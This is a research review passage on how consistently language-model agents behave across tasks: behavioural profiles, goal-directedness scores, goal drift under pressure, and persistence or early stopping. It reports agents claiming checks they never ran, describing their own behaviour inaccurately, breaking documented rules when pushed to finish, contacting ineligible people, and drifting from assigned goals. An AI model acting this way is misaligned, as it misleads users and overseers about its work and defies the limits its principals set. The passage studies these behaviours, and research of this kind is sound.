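Song and colleagues avoided unmatched runs by producing the trajectories themselves. They gave 18 models the same 86 everyday tasks, in areas such as travel, nutrition and personal finance, and repeated each task three times. Every model had the same system prompt and the same four tools, for searching the web, running Python code, questioning the user and delivering its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 18 models, also played the user.

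The researchers described each run on 23 axes, which three of them and three language models had worked out by reading earlier trajectories. Each axis is a question with a fixed list of answers. One question is how the agent checked its first result: with a tool, by showing a manual check, by claiming a check without showing it, or not visibly at all. A language model assigned the answers without knowing which model had produced the run. Where at least two of three human annotators agreed on an answer, the language model gave the same answer 84% of the time. All three humans agreed on only 47% of the answers, so some axes are hard to judge.

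A model's profile is how often it received each answer on each axis. The profiles differ in ways a customer would notice. For example, when information was missing, most of the larger GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often filled it in without saying so.

To test whether the profiles were stable, the researchers picked some of the tasks at random, built a profile from them, and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the remaining tasks.

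| Tasks in the first profile | Matched to the right model | Matched to the right family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 64% |
| 9 (10%) | 80% | 99% |
| 43 (50%) | 90% | 100% |

Random guessing would identify the right model less than 8% of the time. When each side had half the tasks, every remaining error was a confusion between models of the same family. But models in the same family are not always similar. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the three Qwen models had an average similarity of 0.91, while the three Claude models averaged 0.77, below the average of 0.80 for all pairs. Someone who likes how Claude Opus 5 works therefore can't assume that Claude Haiku 4.5 will work the same way.

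The 90% figure does not measure the strength of a trait, because a model can be easy to recognise without having any strong habits. In a separate set of runs, Song and colleagues found that two runs of the same model on the same task received the same label 64% of the time, compared with 53% for runs of different models. Using the same model therefore raises agreement on a typical axis by only 11 percentage points. Small differences on many axes can still identify a model when combined. If each of 23 independent axes pointed to the right one of two models 60% of the time, a majority of them would do so about 84% of the time, and more tasks would raise that figure further.

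Recognizing a model may also depend on a few habits too superficial to count as traits. A model that fills its headings with emoji is easy to pick out even if how much it checks its work changes completely from one task to the next.

Because the tasks are divided at random, a model's two profiles can match even if it behaves differently on different kinds of task. Suppose a model always asks questions before giving health advice and never asks any before writing software. Both halves will usually contain some of each kind of task, so both profiles will show the same moderate rate of asking, and the match will succeed. The model has a stable if-then profile but no general tendency to ask questions, so a software company that chose it for its curiosity would find that it asks none before writing software.

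Another test in the same study partly addresses this objection. The researchers used eight models and 17 tasks, each from a different domain. They trained a simple classifier to tell pairs of models apart on 16 of the tasks, then tested it on the seventeenth, where it was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some of the habits must therefore carry over to an unfamiliar subject. With labels based on the 46 specific actions in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, accuracy was 87%. But all the runs used the same system prompt, tools and simulated user, so they don't show whether a model would be as recognisable in another company's product.

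### Asking, instructing and retraining

Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each axis. Each model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes on average, compared with 33.3% for random choice. The answers matched the behaviour of the other 13 models almost as often, on 48.7% of the axes, so nearly all the accuracy came from describing behaviour common to assistants in general. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its answers matched its own behaviour 25 percentage points more often than that of other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 described other models better than itself.

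The models' errors in describing their own behavior sometimes make them look better and sometimes worse. In 96% of their answers, the models reported that they explicitly admit mistakes when a user points them out, but on average they did so in only 23% of relevant cases. In 76% of answers, they chose "no visible check" as their usual treatment of a first result, but they left the first result without a visible check in about 60% of relevant cases.

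If these habits are only responses to the situation, changing the instructions should change them. Song and colleagues told two of Google's open Gemma 4 models to adopt, on one axis at a time, the behaviour they normally showed least. Averaged over the 23 axes, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of runs in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. The increase varied widely between axes, as some results for the larger model show.

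| Requested behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Use emoji and ornaments throughout | 16.5% | 98.4% |
| Claim to have checked the first result without showing it | 2.2% | 46.5% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Cite sources throughout | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Use code mainly to verify an answer | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Getting this model to claim a check was far easier than getting it to run one. The contrast was weaker in the smaller model, where claims of checks it did not show rose only from 1.3% to 8.9% and verification by code rose from 0.6% to 1.9%. Overall, though, the two models responded similarly, and their changes on the 22 axes with identical instructions correlated at 0.91.

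A small change doesn't prove that the model has a deep-seated habit. The percentages include runs in which the behaviour could not occur. A model can't restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder if the user never reminds it. Gemma models often finish these tasks without running any code, so an instruction about the purpose of running code can have little effect. The model may also be unable to follow the instruction. The researchers always asked for the rarest behaviour, so ordinary instructions, such as a request to check more often, could work better than the ones they tested.

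The team then tried to move the smaller Gemma model toward Claude Opus 5, the model with the profile most distant from Gemma's. They trained one version to imitate Opus's trajectories and another to prefer them to Gemma's. On 17 new tasks, similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 for the first version and to 0.607 for the second, both changes well within the range expected by chance. The trained versions' similarities to the original Gemma were 0.908 and 0.932, about the same as the similarity between a model's profiles on two halves of the 86 tasks.

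The experiment shows that a few hundred examples of another agent's work are not enough to transfer its way of working. It doesn't show that the habits are deeply rooted, because the training was very light. It left the original weights frozen and adjusted only a small set of added ones, in 27 updates for the first version and 75 for the second. Developers' own post-training is much longer and clearly does change habits, judging by the differences between successive versions of the same model.

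### The same task again, or a different one

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) separately measures how consistently agents work when repeating one task and when moving between tasks. It uses 9,191 software-engineering trajectories from six systems, all built on models from 2024 or early 2025.

They summarised each run with 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of steps that edit files and the share that produce errors. They then trained a program to predict from these features whether the run had succeeded. It was a mediocre predictor. Given one successful and one failed run, it rated the successful one higher 69% of the time. For each run, they calculated how far each feature had raised or lowered the predicted chance of success, which gives a list of 12 numbers, φ. The similarity of runs i and j is the cosine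 of the angle between their lists,

S_ij = (φ_i · φ_j) / (‖φ_i‖ ‖φ_j‖),

which is 1 when the same features push the prediction the same way in the same proportions, and −1 when every push is reversed. The Behavioral Consistency Metric is the average of S over all pairs of a system's runs. The researchers calculated it once for all tasks together and once for repeated attempts at the same task.

| System | All tasks together | Same task repeated | Success rate |
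|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | too few tasks | 25% |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 | 15% |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B succeeded about equally often, but one looks more than ten times as consistent as the other. If this is right, success rates don't show a difference in consistency that would matter a great deal to a customer.

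The gap largely disappears with a simpler calculation. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, with each put on a common scale, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT systems no longer scored higher than the Llama ones. The huge difference therefore depends on the step that converts behaviour into predictions of success. That step can make different runs look alike, because runs of 15 and 25 steps may both count as "short, so likely to succeed". It can also make similar runs look opposite. If the predictor treats 40 steps as neutral, a run of 38 steps slightly raises the predicted chance of success and a run of 42 slightly lowers it, and the cosine reflects the direction of these changes but not how small they are. An agent that always stays close to the neutral point could therefore behave very steadily and still get a low score.

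All three Llama systems ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so the comparison between open and proprietary models is also partly a comparison of scaffolds, as Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge. They also did not vary the randomness of the models' sampling, and more randomness would make any agent less consistent.

Their distinction between consistency within a task and consistency across tasks is more useful than the ranking. All three Llama systems were several times more consistent when they repeated a task than when they moved between tasks, with the model and scaffold held constant. The researchers describe such systems as locally reproducible but globally fragmented. However, they published the simpler calculation only for all tasks together, so it is unclear how large this difference would be without the conversion into predictions of success.

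"Fragmented" also suggests a defect, which can't be inferred from the scores. Even a careful programmer searches for a long time when the cause of a bug is obscure and goes straight to the line when the bug is a misspelt word. An agent will be more consistent on repeated tasks than across tasks if it responds to each kind of task in its own regular way, but also if it has no habits and its actions simply follow from the material in front of it. Telling these two kinds of agent apart would require grouping tasks by what they demand, such as whether the cause of a bug is obvious, and checking whether each agent's pattern returns on new tasks of the same kind.

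## Do effort and goal pursuit carry over from one task to another?

Comparing effort across tasks requires an estimate of how well the agent could have done on each. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) built a score around such an estimate in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

### A score that allows for ability

The score compares three averages:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

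R_actual is the model's average result on the task, R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R_able is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model is fully goal-directed, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

In an invented example, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Its towers average 16.5 cm, but they would average 15.0 cm if it chose blocks at random and 17.2 cm if it used its full ability. Its score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0), or about 0.68. A weaker agent that can average at most 16.5 cm, and does, scores 1 with towers of the same height.

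R_able is the difficult part to estimate. Everitt and colleagues did so by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In their tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the agent can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its error. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights, picking the two blocks that looked tallest, and recording the resulting tower's true height.

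In the second task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to decide how to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Several others were fully goal-directed when they only had to divide the blocks, but most fell short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the only job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It took no more, and the towers it built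 were not the best possible.

Conversation length is not the main explanation for the shortfall, although long conversations can make a model perform worse. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole job themselves. Length did hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some conditions.

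### Is the order of the models a property of the models?

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use the formula. One counted how many readings a model took when its only task was to measure. In the other, a tower of blocks collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The order was again similar, and the researchers suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property of a model.

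The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The researchers judged the similarity by eye from charts, and they tested only eight models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.94. Three of the eight were Gemini models, which did not fit the pattern on the falling tower. The number of readings fit the pattern only when the researchers used medians, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the command to measure. The combined task also includes the measuring, dividing and building that the other three tasks test, so some agreement among the four is to be expected.

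These results come from one simulated world, one scaffold, and models from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the simulation's replies, but most current agents use reasoning models. They rightly note that establishing the measure would require hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

I would worry more about the ability test.

The score rests on the assumption that small jobs need less motivation than large ones, so a model tested on one part alone will do its best. But a single reading of an 8 cm block has a typical error of 0.8 cm, the average of four readings 0.4 cm, and the average of sixteen 0.2 cm. Accuracy in this test therefore depends largely on how many readings the model takes. A model that took one reading per block in both small and large jobs would appear to have poor ability but could score a perfect 1. The score measures how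 much effort drops as a job grows and misses low effort already present in the small job. Requiring sixteen readings in the ability test would be a simple improvement.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested with encouragement and discouragement, did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged. Even when encouraged, it performed below what its measured ability allowed.

No published work seems to replicate the score on 2026 models. The closest is *OS-Marathon* (2026), which tested computer-use agents on long, repetitive tasks. Many agents failed to keep going through all the repetitions, even when they did each subtask correctly in isolation. This resembles the drop in measuring, but without an estimate of R_able, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to lack of effort.

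*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does hold ability fixed. It includes 28 tasks in which a shared workspace contains a problem assigned to nobody. Kimi K3.1 Pro can solve these problems alone at both its default and its high reasoning setting. As a teammate, it passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at the high one. At the high setting it wrote 26% more, but it made fewer tool calls per run (54 instead of 89) and read less of the workspace. So the model put more effort into its assigned task but paid less attention to everything around it. It showed less initiative, but by Everitt and colleagues' definition it may not have become less goal-directed, since nobody had given it the other problem as a goal.

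Effort also varies with the kind of task. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models to rate their motivation for many different tasks from 0 to 100. The category of task explained 68% of the variance in the ratings, with programming near the top and repetitive jobs near the bottom. A model's ratings before the task correlated at 0.31 with the effort scores a language model gave its work. Part of that correlation may reflect ability, because one of the repetitive jobs was to count to a billion, which no model can finish in a reply. A general drop in effort on dull tasks would also be compatible with rank-order consistency, in which the models that try harder than others on one task also do so on another.

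### Failing to pursue a goal, or misreading the map

Everitt and colleagues inferred ability from separate tests. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examined the model's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole map shown as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

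The model chose a best possible step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so when there were no walls, and did so 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Its wrong moves were rare, but 75% of them went toward the key. Lack of ability doesn't explain these detours well, since the model had no trouble with the harder version.

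The model's mistakes in the mazes are much harder to explain. It may have misread the map, in which case a wrong step could still be a sensible attempt to reach the goal. To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is in each square from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it did badly on walls.

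They then checked whether each wrong step would have been a best step on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% would have been. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. A purely behavioural test would have counted all of these steps as failures of goal pursuit.

Some of the matches will be accidents. Where two of the four directions lead toward the goal, even an unrelated map would make a wrong step look right half the time. The recovered maps mostly gave the same directions as the real ones, which should make such accidents rarer, but the study reports no chance level for comparison. The probe also makes mistakes. The model's steps fitted the real map about 87% of the time and the recovered one only 82.5%, so the model was evidently using information that the probe missed. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's choices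 changed only if every layer was altered at once, so it is uncertain whether the recovered map guides the steps. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether some models pursue goals more consistently than others.

There is better causal evidence from programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 components of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B whose output represents the next step of a task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They copied this output from a Python task, three tokens before the step began, into a C++ task. In about 87% of cases, the model then carried out the copied step in C++. Further experiments suggest that the model often recomputes its goal from the task description and the progress visible in the text so far, rather than carrying the goal along as it writes. If agents generally work this way, how well an agent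 keeps its goal will depend on what else has accumulated in its context.

### Losing the goal along the way

Goal drift occurs when an agent moves away from its assigned goal over a long run. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles promoting the other goal, but were never told to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

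In a second set-up, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, apparently because they continued the pattern of their own earlier actions. Replacing the first phase with equally long filler caused much less drift, so the length of the text was not the main reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never bought the wrong stocks after its own first phase, sometimes did so after a first phase written by GPT-4o mini.

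A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and several continued its drift. Some bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. These models may have misunderstood the task rather than held the goal weakly, since GPT-5 mini stopped doing this once the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including existing holdings, to serve the goal.

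### Do some models drift more than others?

Newer models clearly resist the original pressure better than GPT-4o mini. Among models of similar age, the ranking depends on the test. The table includes results from *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents a rule to follow and placed arguments against it in code comments.

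| Test | Less drift | More drift |
|---|---|---|
| Profit goal, weakly worded, under pressure (Arike and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Return to the emissions goal, strongly worded (Arike and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over a drifted fund (Menon and colleagues) | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Rule favours efficiency, comments favour security (Saebo and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | GPT-5 mini |
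| Rule favours privacy, comments favour usefulness (Saebo and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score above 0.9 in the fund test but was the steadiest model in the coding test. GPT-5 mini held to its goal in the fund test, but by the ninth of twelve coding requests it was breaking the efficiency rule in every run. Its steadiness in the fund test therefore did not predict its behavior in the coding test. The tests differ in wording, goals and scaffold, so it is hard to say which change reversed the order.

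GPT-5 mini's behaviour looks less erratic when described as an if-then profile. The model gave way on an efficiency rule that told it to skip a security check when comments appealed to security. Its behaviour hardly changed when comments argued against privacy. This drift may come from a stable preference for security and privacy, and some developers would welcome it. Saebo and colleagues tested three pairs of values, with one small codebase for each, so it is unknown whether the profile is stable.

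Of the models Menon and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. They also ran a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to see insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered better in the emergency room than in the fund simulation after taking over from an agent that had drifted. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, which had withstood ordinary pressure in the fund simulation, did not fully withstand it in the emergency room. GPT-5.1 is therefore the best candidate for a model with general resistance to drift, though the evidence comes from two rather similar simulations with five or ten runs per condition.

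Average scores can also hide different kinds of drift. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose one agent has a drift of 0.5 in every run, while another has 0 in half its runs and 1 in the other half. Both average 0.5, but only the first is predictable from one run to the next. The first has a mean squared error of 0.25, all of it from bias, and the second has 0.50, half of it from variance. Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs for most of the models that took over a fund that had already drifted, so a ranking based on a handful of runs could easily change.

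### Long jobs without pressure

Most agents work without a stream of emails arguing against their instructions. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) followed current agents as they built computer games from scratch, which typically took hours and around a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed samples of their actions and judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's still served the task, as did 100% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke procedure, for example by starting to code when asked only to plan.

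The models all scored close to the maximum on goal retention, so it barely distinguishes them. They differed more in how they checked their work. The two GPT agents used about 90% of their debugging commands for full builds and tests of the running game, while Kimi K3 used 63.5% of its commands for checks that never displayed the game. Players much preferred the GPT agents' games. However, each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, so this difference in diligence may come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

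The same study shows why drift is hard to define. Late in its largest jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in 91.4% of sampled actions. Nearly all the other actions still served the goal, mostly because the plan had been extended with approval. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes existing measures of drift as early and non-standardized, and distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

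An agent's behavior is harder to interpret when its goal has not been fully stated. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent sent client emails for a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm while a manager kept asking it to reach more people. When the instructions said who was eligible, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15, with the same model, data and pressure. The term "drift" does not fit the second result well, because the agent had never been given the limits it broke. Someone who saw only the emails would still have described one agent as careful and the other as reckless.

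## Does persistence come from the model or from its instructions?

In the falling-tower test, models with the same instructions differed in how readily they rebuilt the tower, which suggests that persistence comes from the weights. But developers also add persistence by telling an agent in its prompt to keep going, or by programming the scaffold to send it back to work whenever it stops. An agent that works through the night could be doing so because of its training, its prompt or its scaffold.

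### Telling an agent to keep going

OpenAI recommended such an instruction for GPT-4.1, a model it released in 2025. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-4.1*, suggests that the system prompt remind the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI reports that these three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, by close to 20%.

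That is a large gain for three short paragraphs, but it reveals little about persistence. OpenAI presumably compared the same model with and without the reminders, but the guide gives neither score. It does put the agent's best result at 55%. If that includes the reminders, a rise of 20 percentage points would mean that the agent started at 35%, and a relative rise of 20% that it started at about 46%. There is also no separate figure for the persistence reminder. OpenAI puts the effect of planning alone at 4%, so the other two may share most of the rest. (OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated.)

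Even this gain depends partly on the model's weights. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors did, and attributes the gain to how closely the model followed the reminders. Other models may hardly respond to similar instructions. The Gemma models in the *AGENTHABIT* study, for example, barely changed their behavior when told to verify their answers with code.

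### Sending an agent back to work

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied what added persistence does when an agent can't finish a job properly. The researchers wrote three workplace tasks in which the agent couldn't do everything the user asked without breaking a documented rule. It could break the rule, or stop short and report back. In half of the runs without a user present, the researchers added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished. The scaffold also told the agent to reread the request and continue whenever it tried to stop, up to six times.

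| Model | Runs that broke the rule | Runs that broke the rule, with added persistence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27.1% |
| All four | 29.2% | 58.3% |

With added persistence, the three open models together broke the rule 68.8% of the time, up from 38.9%, and the overall rate doubled. The situation therefore made a great difference, but the models still differed widely. Even with added persistence, GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, broke the rule less often than any of the open models did without it.

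*MedicalHarness* (2026), like generalizability theory, splits the variation in scores into shares for the model, the scaffold, the fit between them (the interaction) and repeated runs. By this method, the model accounts for about 61% of the variance in the table's eight average rates, the added persistence for 37% and the interaction for 2%. Without GPT-5.6 Luna, the model's share falls to 20% and the share of the added persistence rises to 74%. Whether rule-breaking here looks like a trait or an artifact therefore depends on whether the comparison includes GPT-5.6 Luna.

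The averages also hide differences between tasks. In a task about releasing software, the open models broke the rule in 97.9% of the runs with added persistence, while GPT-5.6 Luna never did. In a task about clearing stored records, GPT-5.6 Luna broke it in 11 of 16 runs (69%), compared with an average of 56.2% for the open models. This could be an if-then profile, but one task of each kind is not enough to tell.

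These rates measure persistence only indirectly, because an agent that tries every permitted route for hours before reporting failure is persistent but breaks no rule. The comparison also understates the effect of instructions to continue, because all agents already had the scaffold's standard system prompt, which included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete.

The same treatment helped when the agents could make progress. On ten hard optimisation problems, Lee and colleagues found that the average quality of the open models' solutions rose from 0.628 to 0.650 with the extra line alone, and to 0.780 when the scaffold also sent the models back up to six times. Most of the gain came from sending them back, though doing so more than four times brought no further improvement.

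The user's behaviour also affected how often the open models broke the rule. When a scripted user kept asking why the agent had taken its last action, the models broke it in 41.7% of runs, close to the rate without added persistence. When the user simply expressed trust, the models broke it in 65.3% of runs.

In a larger follow-up, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested 12 open models in 97 scenarios, and the comparison runs left out the standard instructions to continue. When the rule was in an internal document, added persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user had stated the rule, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. Differences between models were much larger than the effect of added persistence. With added persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

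This study also helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scaffold. In some pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only with added persistence. In half of these pairs, it did so before the scaffold had sent it back even once, so the opening instructions were enough. When the scaffold responded to a stop with an automated notice that did not ask the agent to continue, in 23 of 24 comparisons violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without added persistence. The content of the scaffold's message therefore seems to matter more than the interruption itself.

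### Stopping at a dead end

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured persistence without relying on rule-breaking. They took programming repairs that an agent could normally complete and introduced a fault in its working environment, such as making the source files read-only. For each kind of fault, they defined what the agent must have seen to know that it needed outside help, and they counted continuing to work after that point as over-persistence.

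Eight models worked in the same scaffold with a limit of 80 steps. Agents could end a run by reporting that they had not verified the repair. On faults that only outside help could fix, they had enough evidence after an average of 7.5 steps but then made another 38.9 tool calls. They used all 80 steps in 34.0% of runs. The two GPT-5.6 models never did so, and the two Qwen3-Coder models did so in less than 1% of runs. But the published figures imply a rate above 85% for Kimi K2.5.

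The models had the same tasks, tools and instructions, so a gap this large must come mostly from the models themselves. Differences in ability do not easily explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the eight at ordinary repairs and the smaller Qwen3-Coder model was the worst, yet neither kept going until the limit.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Kimi K2.5's share fell by 73 percentage points. With the tool, no model exceeded 26%, so most of the difference between the models disappeared. The tool masked Kimi K2.5's disposition to continue, much as resets masked Claude Sonnet 4.5's disposition to stop early.

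The tool's effect also depended on the model. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have. GPT-5.6 Terra used it readily, but in nine runs it gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. An agent that sensibly stops at permanent obstacles can therefore still give up too soon on temporary ones under the same instructions.

### Training an agent to stop or continue

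*Back to Basics* and a study of command-line agents changed the training and kept the scaffold the same. They provide better evidence than comparisons of commercial models, which cannot show which part of the training made the models differ.

*Back to Basics* (2026) describes a web agent that practised on episodes containing only one or two basic skills. Afterwards it stopped early on whole tasks. Its median run shrank from 18 steps to 9 on one set of new tasks, and from 40 to 8, 80 to 9 and 100 to 14 on three public benchmarks. (On the second of these benchmarks, the trained agent had a lower limit of 40 steps, but its typical run ended long before that.)

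The researchers then repeated the training without the final step of each episode, in which the agent declares that it is done. On the two sets of tasks they retested, the median run now reached the 40-step limit. The agent succeeded on 34.4% of the new tasks, compared with 39.2% for the agent that stopped early, a difference well within chance. Removing one kind of step from the training data had changed the agent from stopping too soon to hardly ever stopping. The habit was in the weights and appeared on several sets of tasks, but it had little to do with judging whether a task was complete.

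*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) trained four versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do command-line jobs by imitating about 59,000 trajectories from a stronger model. The versions differed in how much of each trajectory they learned from, with cutoffs ranging from about 4,000 to about 16,000 tokens. All four then attempted the same tasks eight times each in the same scaffold.

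| Successful attempts | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Repairing a Fortran build | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Writing a simple web scraper | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| A task in the text editor Vim | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Dang and colleagues interpret this as a move from stopping too early to continuing too long. An agent can complete the Fortran build only by recovering from a failed build, and the version trained on the longest trajectories did best on that task. On the web scraper, that version often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it. Between the 12,000-token and 16,000-token versions, some tasks gained 18 successes in total and others lost 19. The average length of successful runs also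 rose from 10.8 steps to 12.7.

If this is right, training produced a fairly general tendency to continue, which helped when the first attempt had failed and did harm when it was already good enough. This fits the formula for propensities with a lower and an upper limit. A developer who tests persistence only on tasks where the first attempt fails will conclude that more persistence is always better.

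But the evidence from individual tasks is thin. Even the difference between 3 and 7 successes out of 8 would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two versions were equally good, and the paper highlights the tasks that best illustrate the pattern. The Vim task also fits the explanation poorly, because the 4,000-token version, which is supposed to give up early, averaged 28.3 steps per run, compared with 23.1 for the 16,000-token version. Longer trajectories also contain more examples of how to repair things, so the last version may have gained skill as well as persistence.

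### Continuing without making progress

An agent can also keep working and get nowhere. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, therefore define persistence by verified results. What they call quantitative goal persistence means continuing until an outside checker has confirmed the requested number of different, valid items. If D is the set of different items the agent has submitted so far, V(x) is 1 when item x is valid, and N is the number requested, the job is complete when

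|{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N.

Suppose a user asks for 50 items and the agent submits 60, of which 15 are repeats and 5 are invalid. Only 40 count, so the agent must continue even if it believes it has finished.

The researchers tested three GPT models in two agent frameworks. Some tasks required finding 10 to 100 items in software projects, and others required completing 3 to 20 small jobs, each with its own check. The table gives the range of success rates across the six combinations of model and framework.

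| What the scaffold does | Finding items | Completing small jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent decide when to stop | 3–31% | 0% |
| Refuses to let it stop early | 3–47% | 0% |
| Also keeps track of verified progress | 69–78% | 25–50% |

Refusing to let agents stop made little difference because many of them had not been stopping early. When searching for items in the LangGraph framework, GPT-4.1 mini used up its budget in 92% of runs, and most of what it submitted repeated earlier items. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 58% of its runs in the same framework. Both had low success rates, at 8% and 17% respectively. If persistence means continuing to work, GPT-4.1 mini was persistent and GPT-5.4 often was not, but neither was persistent under the definition based on verified results.

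GPT-5.4's early stopping did not carry over between tasks. On the small jobs, it stopped early in 46% of runs in the other framework but never in LangGraph. In this case, neither the model nor the framework alone predicts whether the agent will stop early.

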